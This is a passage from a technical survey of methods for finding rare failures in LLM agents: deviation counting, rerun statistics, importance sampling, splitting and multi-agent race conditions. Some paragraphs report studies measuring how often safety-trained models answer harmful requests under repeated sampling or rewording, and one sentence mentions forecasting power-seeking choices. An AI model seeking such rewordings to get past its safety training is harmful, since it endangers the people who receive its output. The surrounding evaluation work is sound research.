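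Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, addresses this problem directly. His tool keeps the early part of a failed run, draws one action again from the same model, and lets the agent carry on from there. It repeats this many times and measures how much the failure rate falls. Since the agent also makes all its later choices again, the results need some care. For a run in which the refund agent has made both slips, they would be:

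| Step drawn again | Chance that the agent still pays the wrong customer |
|---|---|
| Any of steps 1 to 4 | 0.04%, because it must make both slips again |
| Any of steps 5 to 13 | 2%, because it has already matched the wrong customer |
| Any of steps 14 to 20 | 100% |

Step 5 seems to matter as much as step 13, although it has nothing to do with the failure. Shah's solution is to pick the last step at which drawing again still makes a clear difference. Here that is step 13, one of the two slips, but the rule misses step 4, which was also necessary.

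For such cases the tool has a second method, based on Shapley values, a standard way to divide credit among contributors. It holds many combinations of steps fixed and averages how much each step adds to the chance of failure. In an artificial example that failed only when two steps both went wrong, it gave those steps 0.44 and 0.45 and a third step almost nothing. The total of 0.909 nearly matched the exact answer of 0.91. Shah tested both methods only on small artificial models with known causes. The methods could help identify failures that need two deviations, but there is no evidence yet of how common such failures are.

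### Failures that build up gradually

A small bound would work badly if agents usually failed through many small errors. Shen and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on this. They ran a coding agent eight times on each of 150 tasks and selected failed runs from tasks it solved two to six times. They rebuilt the state at many points in each failed run and let the agent continue repeatedly from each point to estimate its chance of success there. This took 15,576 continuations for 47 failed runs.

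A failure counts as a "cliff" if one step accounted for at least half of the total loss, and as "erosion" otherwise. Of the 47 failures, 17 were cliffs and 30 were erosion. With a second, weaker agent, 20 were cliffs and 40 were erosion. In one of the clearest cliffs, the agent ran a file search that led it to the wrong part of the program. It succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations from before that step and in none from after it.

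The shape of the decline doesn't show how many deviations a failure needs, so we can't conclude that about a third of failures need one deviation and the rest need several. When the refund agent makes both slips, its chance of paying the right customer falls from 99.96% to 98% at step 4, and then to zero at step 13. This failure is a cliff, with 98% of the loss at one step, but it needs two deviations. Erosion doesn't prove that a failure needs many deviations either, because the agent's default actions can also lower its chances a little at a time. Small drops are also hard to measure. In simulations based on their own data, Shen and colleagues' method located the largest drop exactly only 28% of the time.

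A further limitation is that the agent solved the tasks roughly half the time, so its failures on them may be quite different from one that happens once in 2,500 runs.

In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) argues more strongly for gradual failure. He used records of 22 models that each attempted 108 tasks three times, and compared each model's successful and failed runs on the same task. For each task, he listed the tools used in most of the successful runs by other model families. Halfway through, failed runs matched this list about as well as successful ones, and a clear difference appeared only near the end. Lee concludes that agents drift off course and that no single early mistake decides the outcome.

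That conclusion goes too far, because Lee's measure compares only the names of the tools. An agent that reads the wrong file uses the same tool as one that reads the right file. In Shen and colleagues' data, the largest drop typically came 28% of the way through the run, and in 81% of cases the step was just a read. Lee's measure would not detect most of these mistakes until they led the agent to use different tools. The two sets of results may therefore be compatible, because an early misunderstanding could take much longer to change which tools the agent uses.

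Lee also found that calls to tools outside the list tend to follow one another. After one such call, the chance that the next would also be off the list rose by 22.7 percentage points from the usual 18.1%. This could support a small bound, despite appearing to count against one. If the first deviation makes another wrong step the most likely action, that step becomes the default and doesn't count as a deviation. But Lee's average increase would bring the chance to only about 41%, so the next call would still usually be on the list. In some runs, one deviation is probably enough to make all the remaining wrong steps the most likely ones, but averages can't show how many.

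*The Cost of Failure* (2026) tested whether errors accumulate. The researchers paused runs partway and inserted one or more failed actions, with their error messages, into the agent's history without changing the environment. One failed action lowered the success rate by 4.3 to 4.7 percentage points, and three lowered it by 8.2 to 8.8. Inserting neutral text of the same length did less harm, so longer histories explain only part of the effect. Errors of this kind evidently add up, but a single one seldom ruins a run. An action that changes a database could do far more damage than these errors, which were designed to leave the environment unchanged.

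### Failures that need no unusual choice

Many failures occur when an agent does what it usually does. In Lee's data, 65% of model-task combinations failed all three times. Shen and colleagues' first agent failed all eight attempts at 28 of its 150 tasks, and their weaker agent failed all eight at 65. When Luan and colleagues reran their failed web tasks, 41% of the failures recurred all three times.

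A few runs can't prove that the default path fails, but it very likely does in most of these cases. An ordinary run would then find the failure, as would a search with a bound of zero. Like the easy bugs in SCTBench, these failures can't be used to judge whether a sophisticated search is worthwhile. When the default path already fails, a developer can try deviations from it to learn how to repair the run, but this adds little to the search for failures.

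A bound on the model's choices will also miss failures that start elsewhere. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced each of 95 failed runs to the earliest event that led to the failure, and classed that event as a decision in only 40. Like the kernel bugs that need an interrupt, an agent failure may occur only when a tool times out. To find it, the tester has to include the timeout among the possible deviations.

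### How to measure the fewest deviations

No published study seems to have measured the minimum number of deviations needed to cause an agent failure. *FALAT* (2026) has the closest definition, the smallest set of steps that would give the right result if corrected. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) looks for the earliest single step where taking the ideal action would have given the right result, and allows for failures with no such step. Both count corrections, so both would count one step for the refund failure, even though it takes two deviations to cause it.

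The count could be measured directly with existing tools. The experiment needs an open-weight model with repeatable output, a simulated environment that the tester can restore, and an oracle that checks the final state. The tasks should be ones where the default run succeeds and the agent fails in perhaps 1% to 10% of ordinary runs. It could go as follows:

1. Run the agent thousands of times in the ordinary way and collect the failures, recording the probability of every action.
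2. Mark each step of a failed run where the agent did not take its default action.
3. Start again from the beginning, keep just one of those deviations, and follow the default everywhere else. Try each deviation in turn.
4. If none of these runs fails in the same way, try every pair, then every group of three, and so on.
5. Record the smallest number that reproduces the failure.

For a failed run with six deviations, testing each deviation alone and in pairs takes 21 runs, and adding every group of three brings the total to 41. That number of runs is reasonable, given that Shen and colleagues used 331 continuations per failure. For the refund agent, the procedure would remove any irrelevant deviations and leave the two slips.

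Removing one deviation may make a later one impossible. If the agent never searches by surname, it can't pick the wrong person from the results. The tester would need a rule, fixed in advance, for what counts as the same action in a different history, and should report how many failures could not be reproduced. The number of deviations that remain is only an upper limit on how many the failure needs, because another route to it might need fewer. Forced actions can also distort what follows, so the tester should check some of the results with actions that the model sampled itself.

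A second stage would test whether the bound is useful. On new tasks, the tester would give four methods the same budget: trying every run with one deviation and then every run with two, choosing deviations at random, repeating ordinary runs, and repeating ordinary runs at a higher temperature. Each method's score would be the number of different failures it found, weighted by how often each failure occurs in ordinary use. The analogy with threads would hold if most failures needed only one or two deviations and the bounded search found more of them than the random methods did. It would fail if the number of deviations needed to cause a failure grew with the length of the run, because the number of runs to try would then grow exponentially.

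## Which failures do repeated runs miss?

A tester who repeats ordinary runs will probably miss any failure that is much rarer than one in the number of runs. If an agent fails with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent runs all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the highest failure rate that $n$ clean runs leave plausible:

$$p_{\max} = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

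If the true rate were above this limit, the clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. So 300 clean runs rule out a failure rate above about 1%, but an agent that fails 1% of the time fails 10,000 times in a million uses. The last column below gives the chance that the refund agent, which pays the wrong customer once in 2,500 runs, would do so at least once in the test:

| Runs, all successful | 95% limit on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that limit | Chance of seeing the refund failure |
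|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 260,000 | 0.4% |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 | 3.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 11% |
| 7,500 | 0.04% | 400 | 95% |

An agent with 300 clean runs may well fail far less than 1% of the time, but 300 runs aren't enough to show it. At $5 a run, 7,500 runs of a single scenario would cost $37,500. Widely used products need even lower failure rates. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) note in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, so a one-in-a-million behavior would occur about 2,500 times a day. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take three million clean runs.

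### The long tail of rare failures

The best measurements of how many failures are this rare come from ordinary software. Alshammari, Morris and colleagues (2021), in *FlakeFlagger*, ran the complete test suites of 24 Java projects 10,000 times each, restarting the machine between runs so that one run could not affect the next. This took more than five years of computing time. Of the 22,245 tests, 811 sometimes passed and sometimes failed. From how often each one failed, the researchers estimated what share of the 811 a shorter experiment would have found:

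| Reruns | All 811 flaky tests | The 116 in Alluxio, a storage system | The 23 in WildFly, an application server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 45% | 91% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 67% | 100% | 4% |

Each tenfold increase in reruns raised the number of flaky tests found by about half or more, and nothing suggests that 10,000 runs were enough to find them all. More than a third of the 811 flaky tests failed in ten or fewer of the 10,000 runs. A test that fails once in 10,000 runs on average has a 37% chance of passing 10,000 times in a row, so the projects probably contain many more such tests that never failed during the experiment. If so, the table overstates the share of all flaky tests that a short experiment would find.

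One test can also fail in several ways. Rahman, Massey and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Reproducing Timing-Dependent Flaky-Test Failures*, counted 1,167 different failures in the same data, 63% of which had occurred in fewer than ten runs. A tester who records only whether a test passed may overlook a rare, serious failure in a test that also has a common, harmless one. An agent's overall failure rate can hide a rare failure in the same way.

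Language models have a similar tail. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always taking the highest-scoring token, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. The number of samples also changed which models looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more of them after about 1,000 samples per request.

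Some of that increase may come from mistakes by the oracle, which was another language model. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests.

### Changing the conditions instead of adding runs

More runs don't help if the test conditions prevent the failure. Two earlier studies, which used other machines, had found flaky tests in the same versions of some of these Java projects. In 10,000 reruns, Alshammari and colleagues detected only 10 of the 20 flaky tests from one study and 28 of the 70 from the other. For the second study, they could check the old logs, which confirmed that the tests they missed were flaky.

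Rahman and colleagues repeated the whole experiment several years later, on machines with twice as much memory, and only 139 of the 811 tests were flaky again. Part of this drop comes from a stricter rule, which counted a failure only if it occurred at least three times. A failure with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 would occur that often in only 8% of such experiments.

But rarity can't explain why later reruns missed the flaky tests in Spring Boot, a framework for building Java applications. It had 163 flaky tests in the first experiment, and ten reruns would have found 71% of them. In the second experiment, 10,000 reruns found none. The project's own code was the same, though some of the libraries it depends on may have changed. Across all the projects, Rahman and colleagues attribute 472 of the failures they could not reproduce to temporary network or disk problems, such as a failure to look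 up a server's address.

Their tool, FlakeRake, changes the conditions on purpose. It pauses one thread at a chosen point so that another can overtake it:

1. It runs the test five times and records each place where the program does something related to timing, such as reading the clock or taking a lock.
2. It runs the test again with a pause at all of these places, usually of five seconds.
3. If the test fails, it repeatedly splits the set of pauses in half to find a smaller set that causes the same failure.
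4. It runs the test five more times with the smaller set, and keeps that set if the same failure occurs at least three times.

One test logs an error and checks that the program sends an email about it within five seconds. It had failed once in the original 10,000 runs. When the researchers ran it on its own 10,000 more times, it never failed. With a pause just before the program sends the email, it failed every time.

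The results for all 1,167 failures were:

| Method | Failures reproduced | Failures reproduced in more than half of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| FlakeRake | 136 | 107 |
| Rerunning the whole test suite 10,000 times | 127 | 0 |
| Rerunning the single test 10,000 times | 115 | 0 |

FlakeRake's lead in the number of failures reproduced is small, but it is far better at reproducing a failure repeatedly, which a programmer needs in order to debug it. Reruns are still necessary, because FlakeRake missed 111 of the 247 failures that the three methods together reproduced. It also caused hundreds of failures that were not in the original data, some of which may never happen in practice. About a quarter of the failures that only FlakeRake found were tests exceeding a time limit, which a five-second pause can cause even if no real machine would ever be that slow.

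For an agent, the conditions include what the customer writes as well as how fast the tools respond. Suppose the refund agent pays the wrong person once in 100 runs when a customer leaves out the order number, and 1% of customers leave it out. These customers account for one wrong payment in every 10,000 refunds. A tester who samples real requests at random needs about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing such a payment, but only about 300 if every test request leaves out the order number. The tester can then multiply the failure rate by 1% to estimate how often this failure occurs in ordinary use.

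Even rewording a request can greatly change how likely a model is to answer harmfully. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword each of 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways, without changing the meaning or trying to get around the models' safety training. For one request, the estimated probability that Llama-3.1-8B would answer harmfully was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the worst of the 25 rewordings. A tester who got ten thousand harmless answers to the original wording would have learned almost nothing about the risk from that rewording.

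### Forecasting from the worst cases in a sample

Differences between requests can also help a tester predict failures that have not happened yet. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that each request has its own probability of producing an unwanted behavior. In a small sample of requests, all of these probabilities may be too low for the behavior to occur. But the highest ones still show how quickly the probabilities rise toward the extreme, and extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests how to continue the pattern:

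1. Measure the probability for each request in a sample of 100 to 1,000.
2. Take the ten highest probabilities and convert each probability $p$ to the score $-\log(-\log p)$.
3. Fit a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the number of requests expected in deployment, and convert the score there back to a probability.

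As a simplified example with two points instead of ten, suppose the tenth-highest probability among 1,000 requests is $10^{-6}$ and the highest is $10^{-4}$. The worst request in 100 has an exponent of about −6, and the worst in 1,000 has an exponent of −4. On the straight line, each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies the exponent by the same factor, which is two thirds here. The exponent should therefore be −2.67 for the worst request in 10,000 and −1.78 for the worst in 100,000. An exponent of −1.78 is a probability of about 1.7%, so someone who repeated that request 60 times would probably see the behavior.

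Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous information. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were that close. A forecast that is too low makes a model look safer than it is. The method made this error in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to the whole sample.

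The forecasts depend on only ten requests, so an unusual sample can distort them, and a small sample may not reach far enough into the tail for the straight line to hold. The method also assumes that later requests come from the same distribution as the sample, but people trying to misuse a model will change their requests when the first ones fail.

For agents, the first step is the main obstacle. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer from the model's token probabilities, which takes a single pass through the model. That shortcut doesn't work for a failure that an agent can reach through many different sequences of tool calls. The forecast reduces the number of requests to test, but the tester would still have to run the agent thousands of times on each one to measure probabilities as low as the refund agent's 0.0004.

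The researchers also forecast whether a model would choose options such as gaining power, but they used multiple-choice questions. They acknowledge that a model's answers to these questions may not match its behavior in a more open-ended setting.

### Making failures likelier and correcting for it

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs per request. The tester alters the system so that it fails more often, then gives each failing run a weight that corrects for the alteration. With $N$ runs of the altered system, the estimated failure rate is

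$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,f(x_i),$$

where $p(x_i)$ is the probability of run $i$ in the original system, $q(x_i)$ is its probability in the altered one, and $f(x_i)$ is 1 if the run failed and 0 if it didn't.

The earlier correction of the refund agent's failure rate by a factor of 25 is a simple case. If the tester raises only the probabilities of the two slips, from 0.02 to 0.1 each, every failing run has a weight of $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$. The expected ten or so failures in 1,000 runs give an estimate of $10 \times 0.04 / 1{,}000 = 0.0004$, which is the true rate.

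Wu and Hilton (2024) did much of the early work on this problem for language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They estimated how often three tiny models, given random strings of tokens, would pick a particular token as the most likely to come next. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, which were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. With only 65,536 model calls per estimate, importance sampling generally did better than extrapolating from the model's internal activity, and both did better than plain sampling.

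However, many of the estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's results using the known probabilities, which a tester would not have. Parulekar and Liu (2026) used the same benchmark without that adjustment in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because it had found no input that produced them.

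Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to complete answers. They changed the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, and mixed in the original model's probabilities to keep the importance weights from becoming extreme. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain sampling to reach similar accuracy. For example, 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

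They checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary answers to each request. If the chance of a harmful answer is one in 10,000, that sample would contain only one on average, so the check is weakest for the rarest behavior. The method also needs access to the model's weights, which rules out most hosted models.

A tester can alter the inputs instead of the model. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports that a model's errors cluster in certain parts of the input space. Its method draws more questions from those parts, then weights the results in the same way to estimate the overall error rate.

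### Why long runs make the correction unreliable

In the refund example, the tester knew which two steps to alter. A tester who didn't know might raise every unusual action at all 20 steps from 0.02 to 0.1, which lowers the default action from 0.96 to 0.8. The agent still pays the wrong customer in one run out of 100, but now every step affects the weight. Each default action multiplies it by $0.96/0.8 = 1.2$, and each unusual action multiplies it by 0.2:

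| Unusual actions besides the two slips | Weight of the run | Share of failures in the altered test | Share of failures in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.06 | 2% | 48% |
| One | 0.18 | 8% | 36% |
| Two or more | 0.03 or less | 90% | 16% |

Nearly half of the true failure rate now comes from runs that make up only 2% of the failures in the test. A test of 300 altered runs has about a 5% chance of including any of them, so most such tests will give an estimate that is much too low. The tester will see a few failures with small weights and no sign that others are missing.

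Altering every step makes each run about 1.7 times as informative as an ordinary one, while altering just the two steps that matter makes it 25 times as informative. If the agent took 60 steps and the same two slips caused the failure, altering every step would make each run less than 1/200 as informative as an ordinary one.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, address the same problem for generated text, where the weight is a product over all the tokens. They train a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often, penalize it for departing from the original, and adjust the penalty according to how uneven the weights have become. They warn that the copy may still miss some routes to the event, because the weights contain no information about routes that never appear in the samples.

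For one family of events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, this method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples from GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million parameters, 95% of estimates for events this rare were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. Yang and colleagues give agents that might delete a database or make an irreversible payment as their motivation, but they tested text generation by GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, a somewhat larger model.

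Angell and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, a way to extend their method to conversations. A simulated user would reply to the altered model, and the weight would be the product of the ratios for all the model's turns. The user's replies would need no correction, because the same simulator would produce them whichever version of the model it was talking to. The result could be no more accurate than the simulator, and the weights would become less stable as the conversation got longer.

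*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) uses a similar product of weights for a robot, which does act over many steps but is not a language-model agent. The robot fails about 3.6 times in 10,000 runs, so a tester would see one failure in about 2,800 ordinary runs.

### Copying runs that are heading for a failure

Splitting lets a tester see more failures without changing any probabilities. The tester starts many runs, stops them partway, copies those that seem closer to failing and drops some of the others. Each copy gets a share of the original run's weight, so the extra copies don't inflate the estimated failure rate.

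Suppose a tester starts 1,000 runs of the refund agent and stops them after step 4. About 20 of them will have searched by surname and taken the first match. The tester drops the rest, which can no longer pay the wrong customer, makes 50 copies of each of the 20 and lets these 1,000 copies run to the end. About 20 of the copies will skip the account comparison and pay the wrong customer. The estimated failure rate is then

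$$\frac{20}{1{,}000} \times \frac{20}{1{,}000} = 0.0004.$$

The first stage takes 4,000 steps and the second takes 16,000, as many steps in total as 1,000 ordinary runs. The failure would have had only a 33% chance of appearing at least once in those 1,000 runs.

Liu and colleagues use splitting on partly written answers. At regular points, they group the answers by how likely each seems to end in the unwanted behavior, and give each group roughly the same number of continuations. They group answers by the model's internal activity early on, when the text contains few clues, and later by the score a program gives the text. They prove that the estimate of how often the behavior occurs is correct on average however the tester forms the groups, but bad groups make it very inefficient.

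In one test, a small model continued a children's story, and the continuation was highly toxic about once in 80,000 attempts. The efficiency compared with plain sampling was:

| How the method grouped the partial stories | Efficiency (plain sampling = 1) |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.18 |
| By toxicity score throughout | 0.38 |
| By internal activity, then toxicity score (three versions) | 1.01 to 2.16 |

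The best version only doubled the efficiency of plain sampling, and grouping unfinished stories by their toxicity score, the obvious signal, reduced efficiency. A half-written story that will turn toxic usually isn't toxic yet, so its score at that point is a poor predictor of whether it will.

On three kinds of harmful request to a larger model, the average estimates from Liu and colleagues' method were within 14% to 26% of the reference values, closer than those from Angell and colleagues' importance sampling method. However, the probabilities being estimated were not very low, ranging from 0.25% to 3.8%.

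Splitting also lets the tester change the definition of a failure after sampling. When Liu and colleagues widened their definition of a toxic story and reused the old samples, two importance sampling methods gave probabilities about 60% too low, because they had concentrated on stories that met the old definition. The splitting estimates were off by 1% to 14%. This would be useful for testing agents, since testers often have to correct an oracle after seeing what it accepts.

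Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to a model's internal activity instead of its text. Their method starts with many samples, keeps the ones that come closest to producing a chosen token, makes varied copies of those, and repeats with a higher threshold. If, at each of seven thresholds, a tenth of the samples pass, the estimated probability is $0.1^7$, or one in ten million.

Parulekar and Liu's estimates were generally less biased than those of the best existing method, which tended to overestimate. But the existing method scored better when the scoring heavily penalized underestimates, and a tester worried about a catastrophic failure might reasonably prefer it. The new method can also be wrong because it relies on an approximate description of the model's internal activity, and some of the activity it generates may not correspond to any possible text. Parulekar and Liu tested it only on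 single tokens from models with at most four layers.

The language-model experiments on forecasting, importance sampling and splitting all used single answers or single tokens, so their efficiency gains may not carry over to agents that take dozens of steps. Splitting still looks the most practical of these methods for agents. It doesn't need access to the model's probabilities, so a tester could use it with a hosted model as long as the environment runs in a container that can be copied. Because the model samples every action itself, splitting also gives an estimate of the failure rate, unlike a search limited to a few deviations.

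The tester does need to know how to recognize a run that is heading toward a failure. In the refund example, the sign is that the agent searches by surname at step 4. A tester who hadn't thought of that sign might copy the runs that were taking the longest, and would see the agent pay the wrong customer no more often than in ordinary runs.

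## Testing several agents that share files, databases or memory

The refund agent works alone, so its failures come mostly from its own choices. Several agents working on the same files or database at once can also fail because of the order in which their actions take effect. Threads fail in the same way, so the methods for testing threads apply directly. The main complication is that the agents' choices still vary from run to run.

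### How one agent erases another's work

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing that multi-agent systems need better control of simultaneous actions, give the example of two coding agents that change different functions in the same file. Agent A makes one function faster, and agent B fixes a bug in another. With made-up times, it could go like this:

| Time | Action | Changes in the file afterwards |
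|---|---|---|
| 0 s | A reads the file | None |
| 10 s | B reads the file | None |
| 60 s | A writes back its copy, with the faster function | A's only |
| 70 s | B writes back its copy, with the bug fix | B's only |

B's copy still contains the slow function, so saving it erases A's work. Programmers call this a lost update. Neither agent gets an error message, and both report success.

Agents are prone to such conflicts because they take so long between reading and writing. Yang and colleagues point out that a tool call often takes milliseconds, but the model's reasoning takes seconds or minutes. Suppose other agents change a file at random moments, once every ten minutes on average. If an ordinary program takes 5 milliseconds between reading and writing the file, the chance that another agent changes it in between is about 1 in 120,000. If an agent takes a minute, the chance is nearly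 10%.

Simple conflicts between agents should therefore be much easier to trigger than conflicts between threads, where the time in which a conflict can occur may last a few billionths of a second. In *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026), four agents wrote to the same shared item at once and silently overwrote each other's work in all 20 trials. A tester who repeats ordinary runs will often trigger a lost update but may not notice it, because nothing crashes.

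### Which orders need testing

Partial-order reduction, which skips orders that differ only in the sequence of independent steps, works between agents because their contexts are separate. It rarely works within a single agent, because everything the agent reads enters its context. Two tool calls by different agents are independent if neither writes anything that the other reads or writes. Swapping them gives both agents the same results and leaves the shared data in the same state.

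Suppose two agents make three tool calls each. Each agent reads its own instructions, reads a shared file and then writes to that file. An agent's own calls stay in sequence, so the six calls can happen in

$$\binom{6}{3} = 20$$

orders. Reading the instructions conflicts with nothing, and the two reads of the shared file don't conflict with each other. The only conflicts are between each agent's write and the other agent's read, and between the two writes. The 20 orders therefore fall into four groups:

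| Order of the conflicting calls | Number of orders | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A writes before B reads | 4 | Both changes survive |
| B writes before A reads | 4 | Both changes survive |
| Both read, then A writes, then B writes | 6 | A's change is lost |
| Both read, then B writes, then A writes | 6 | B's change is lost |

Four runs, one from each group, are enough. The number of runs this avoids grows quickly as the agents make more calls. If each agent made 20 calls but still read and wrote the shared file only once, there would be about 138 billion orders but the same four groups.

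### Changing the order while the replies vary

With threads, the same schedule always produces the same run if the tester controls everything else. An agent's next call is sampled, so if the tester reruns the agents in a different order, they may also make different calls. The tester then can't tell whether the order or the sampling caused a failure. The tester therefore has to keep the model's replies fixed while changing the order, by replaying recorded replies or by scripting them, as Kohl and colleagues do. Huo and colleagues note that current testing frameworks offer limited support for controlling or recording the random parts of a run.

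A recorded reply is valid only if the agent receives the same text as when it was recorded. In the example, swapping the two writes doesn't change what either agent has read, so the tester can use the same six replies for both orders that lose an update. If B reads the file after A has written to it, B receives different text, and the tester needs a new reply for B's third call. Likewise, A's third call needs a new reply if A reads the file after B has written to it. The four runs therefore need eight replies, whereas running all 20 orders from the beginning would need 120.

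A new reply can also lead to a different tool call. For example, B might find that A's change already fixed the bug and write nothing. The tester then has to recompute the conflicts from that point, much as Flanagan and Godefroid's method does for threads.

The four runs also cover the possible orders for only one set of replies. With other replies, the agents might read different files and conflict somewhere else. The tester should therefore repeat the search with fresh replies and measure how often the agents fail under the worst order. This method treats the replies as random but assumes the worst order, because the order depends on server load and nobody knows its probabilities.

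### A failure in which neither agent makes a mistake

Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, recorded a less obvious conflict on a cluster, a group of services running under common management. Agent A had to repair every service that was running a faulty version of its software. Agent B had to prepare a trial copy of one service, called geo, with the same version that geo was running. The main steps were:

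1. A lists the services and finds three to repair, including geo.
2. B reads geo's version, which is still the faulty one.
3. B creates the trial copy with that version.
4. A repairs the three services on its list, which was made before the trial copy existed.

Both agents reported success, but the trial copy was still faulty and would have received customer traffic at the next release. If either agent had finished before the other started, the copy would have ended up with the right version. Some systems try to prevent conflicts by giving each agent its own files to change. That wouldn't have helped here, because the two agents never changed the same thing.

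The four steps can happen in six orders. The trial copy ends up faulty whenever A makes its list before B creates the copy, and B reads the version before A repairs it. Four of the six orders meet both conditions. This bug has depth 2 by Burckhardt and colleagues' definition, like the pointer example.

The example also suggests using serializability as an oracle. A run is serializable if its result matches what the agents would have produced by working one at a time, in some order. A tester can check this without deciding in advance which order is right. But an agent's work varies even when it runs alone, so an exact comparison would raise many false alarms. Lyu and colleagues instead hand-wrote conditions that the result of either order should meet.

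The tool CoAgent fixes an order for the agents in advance but lets them work at the same time. If an agent changes something that a later agent in the order has already read, CoAgent notifies the later agent, which decides whether the change matters and repairs its own work. CoAgent also undoes and reapplies writes that happen in the wrong order. It holds back actions that it can't undo, such as payments, until every earlier agent has finished.

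The researchers tested CoAgent on ten pairs of tasks, with ten trials of each pair. Without coordination, the agents met the conditions in 13% of trials. With CoAgent, they met the conditions about five percentage points less often than when they worked one at a time, but finished 1.4 times as fast. Locking shared data while an agent used it saved almost no time, because the agents deadlocked an average of 0.81 times per trial.

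Lyu and colleagues chose the pairs to conflict, so the 13% isn't an estimate of how often agents conflict in ordinary use. CoAgent's guarantee of serializability assumes that agents respond correctly to notifications, but in five of the 100 trials an agent misjudged whether a change affected its task. A tester would still need repeated runs to measure how often the protection fails.

CoAgent requires every tool to declare what it reads and writes. A tester could use these declarations to find conflicting calls, but the declarations have to be complete. For example, listing a folder conflicts with creating any new file in it, and a shell command can affect almost anything.

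### Four anomalies, and designs that prevent some of them

Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, a separate paper by the author of *S-Bus*, describes agent systems in TLA+, a mathematical language for specifying how systems behave. A model checker then searched the possible states of small versions and found an example of each of four anomalies:

| Anomaly | What happens |
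|---|---|
| Stale generation | An agent reads a value, another agent changes it while the first is thinking, and the first acts on the old value |
| Phantom tool | An agent plans to use a tool that someone removes before the agent calls it |
| Causal cascade | An agent builds on another agent's result, which the system later withdraws |
| Tool-effect reordering | An agent requests several actions in one order, but they take effect in another |

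The examples need at most two agents and a few operations. Any anomaly that is possible with two agents is also possible with ten, because the other eight can stay idle. But some anomalies need more than two agents, so finding none in a model of a small system does not prove that a larger system is safe.

A framework's design can rule out some conflicts. In AutoGen, a framework for building multi-agent systems, each agent keeps its own state and communicates through messages. Khan points out that the agents therefore have no built-in shared state where one agent's update could overwrite another's.

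This protection disappears if a developer adds shared state. When Khan gave AutoGen agents a shared workspace modeled on a published template, stale generation occurred in 90 of 100 sessions, compared with none of the 500 sessions that used designs without such a workspace. Messages can also cause ordering failures. In an example from Yang and colleagues, an agent starts to carry out a plan before another agent's correction arrives.

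Letta, another framework, lets agents share a block of memory and gives the model the current version at every step. Khan concludes that this rules out stale generation between agents. That conclusion seems too strong, because another agent can change the block while the model is writing its reply. Refreshing the block also doesn't prevent lost updates. When four agents added to a shared block at the same time in each of six rounds, 18 of their 24 additions disappeared.

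Tool-effect reordering can happen with only one agent. The widely used framework LangGraph has a standard component that starts all the tool calls in a model's reply at once. Khan tested it with five steps for setting up a database, from creating it to sending it live traffic, and simulated a different delay for each step. In 24 of the 33 replies that requested more than one call, the effects happened in the wrong order. In some cases, the program sent live traffic to a database that did not exist yet.

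The transcript listed the results in the requested order all 33 times, so a tester who read only the transcript would have missed the failure. The choice of model also mattered, because GPT-4o-mini requested several calls at once in all 30 of its runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 never did. Running the calls one at a time removed the problem. A faster remedy is to run only independent calls in parallel. LLMCompiler, described in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026), does this by first working out which calls depend on others.

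### Which conflicts matter

Khan's *S-Bus* defines a structural race condition as one where two agents read the same version of a shared item and both write changes based on it, the second without rereading the item after the first write. A program can find such cases in a log without judging what the agents wrote, but not every conflict does harm.

The S-Bus tool logs the shared items that each agent requests. When the agent tries to write, S-Bus rejects the write if any of those items have changed, so that the agent can read them again. In a test where agents planned data-processing systems, 590 of 639 writes relied on outdated information without the check, and none of 638 did with it.

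However, removing outdated reads did not improve the agents' work. When each agent wrote to its own item, the results were coherent whether or not the agents had read outdated information. When they all wrote to one item, S-Bus preserved every agent's contribution, but the final text contradicted itself in every trial. Without S-Bus, later writes erased earlier ones, and the final text contradicted itself in 85.6% of trials. A tester who counted only race conditions would have judged S-Bus an improvement and missed the increase in contradictory texts.

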